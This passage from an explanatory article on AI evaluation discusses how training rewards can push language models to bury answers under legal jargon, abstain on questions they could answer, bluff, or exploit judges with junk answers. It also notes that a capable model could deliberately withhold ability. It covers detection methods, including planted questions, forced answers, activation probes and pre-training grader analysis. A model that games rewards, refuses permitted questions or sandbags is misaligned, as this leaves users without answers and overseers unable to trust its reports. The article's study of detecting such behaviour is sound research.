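The answers may also be missing simply because the responses were cut off. The experiment capped responses at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the prompt told the model to put its answer last. Responses averaged 136 tokens early in training and about 250 in the second half. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than the cap allowed. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this explanation from a learned preference against committing to an answer. Rerunning the trained model with a higher cap would help settle the question.

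They also prove that never committing is an optimal response to a reward that ignores commitment. But under the proof's assumptions, a long response earns the same reward with or without a final "yes", so the reward favours non-answers only if committed responses tend to be shorter or if the answer takes up space that jargon could fill. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewarding style can displace answers than that the model adopted abstention as a strategy. Either way, a tenant who received the response would read a page of legal language without learning whether she has to pay.

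Sahoo and Shenk suggest several repairs. Adding points for correct answers would work, but it requires an answer key and a large enough bonus. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would need more than 2 extra points to compete. Deducting points for a missing answer requires no key, but a model could avoid the deduction by writing "yes" every time. Putting the answer first and ending the reward for length before the cap are easy changes that would keep the answer from being crowded out, but they wouldn't show whether it was right.

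None of these experiments needed a model with plans of its own, but a capable model could also withhold ability deliberately.

### Checking whether an abstention is warranted

A check loses its value if training rewards what it measures. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to flag responses that looked lawyerly whatever their content. The score depended mostly on length, which their reward also favoured, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score was no longer informative about correctness. A second check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All twelve case names it found in the trained model's responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. The researchers suspect the model had memorised that name as a pattern. Finding out which cases exist would require searching a case database.

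Planted questions with known answers avoid this weakness if the grader doesn't know which they are. Yue and Vance's questions about the capitals of former states worked this way, and revealed a loss that didn't show in overall accuracy or abstention rates. Planted questions still need a comparison, though. After training with strict judges, Llama declined to answer 89% to 98% of the questions about former capitals it had known before. But it also declined 50% after training with an answer key plus enough random rejections to make it equally cautious, so only the difference is due to the judges' particular doubts. The researchers also had to suspect a problem with former states before they could test for it.

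Planted questions can test some answers that the grader cannot check, as long as the experimenter can. For example, a developer could have reviewers who read no Japanese score Japanese condolence letters and abstentions, while a Japanese speaker separately records which letters are good. If the trained model withholds good and bad letters equally often, its abstentions reflect the reviewers' preferences. The same design works for the three thousand emails if someone pays for a full reading of a few batches. For the mortgage, the developer would have to use old cases whose outcomes the model might have memorised. The design would not work for the piano, because there is no known answer.

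Another check is to force an answer by blocking "I don't know". With an answer key, this shows whether the model can no longer produce the right answer or has only stopped giving it. Yue and Vance recovered 94% of the capitals that their models had declined to name. Even without a key, comparing the forced answer with the one from before training shows whether training changed the answer or only whether the model gives it. The two answers matched for 89% of the capitals that Llama had declined to name and 85% of those that Qwen had. A developer could make the same comparison for the tenant's clause without knowing any law. A match would suggest that the model had stopped giving an answer it could still produce, but that answer might always have been wrong, in which case declining would be an improvement.

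Comparing risk at equal coverage requires an answer key. When answers can't be checked, a developer can still match two models' coverage and compare which questions each one declines. If a model trained on reviewers' approval declines most questions about leases, while another model with the same coverage declines few, the reviewers may have taught the first model to avoid the subject. The developer can't tell from this pattern which model is right about leases.

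Probes look most promising for uncheckable questions, because they read a model's activations and don't require anyone to judge its answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the logic puzzles before the reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented the difference internally, although they no longer reported it.

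But the scores had shifted, and with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the models now bluffed, agreeing with the false verdicts. Resetting the cutoff requires labelled examples from the trained model. Bottman and Oblomkov could get those from their puzzle generator, but a developer studying ten-year mortgages has no such source. A probe trained on checkable questions is also subject to the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, since it may have learned to detect what a reviewer would believe rather than what is true. It can still score uncheckable questions, but nobody can confirm that those scores track the truth.

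The developer can also examine the grader before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that sometimes accept junk, such as a lone bracket, as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. They multiplied how often the starting model produced each kind of junk by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which a model came to exploit the judge, it first used the kind of junk with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only six of these runs. The researchers had taught the models to produce some junk beforehand, because it was otherwise too rare. The models exploited the judge only on hard problems, where junk was often the only reply in its group to earn a reward.

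Lyu and colleagues studied junk answers, but a developer could take similar measurements of abstentions on questions nobody can check. Suppose the starting model declines 10% of lease questions, and the judge approves of 90% of those abstentions but only 40% of the answers. Training will then probably push the model towards declining, and the developer can see this without knowing whether any of the answers are right. She could also train two copies of the model with judges that differ only in how much they favor caution. If the copies then decline different lease questions, the difference between the judges explains at least part of this, because both copies started with the same knowledge of lease law.
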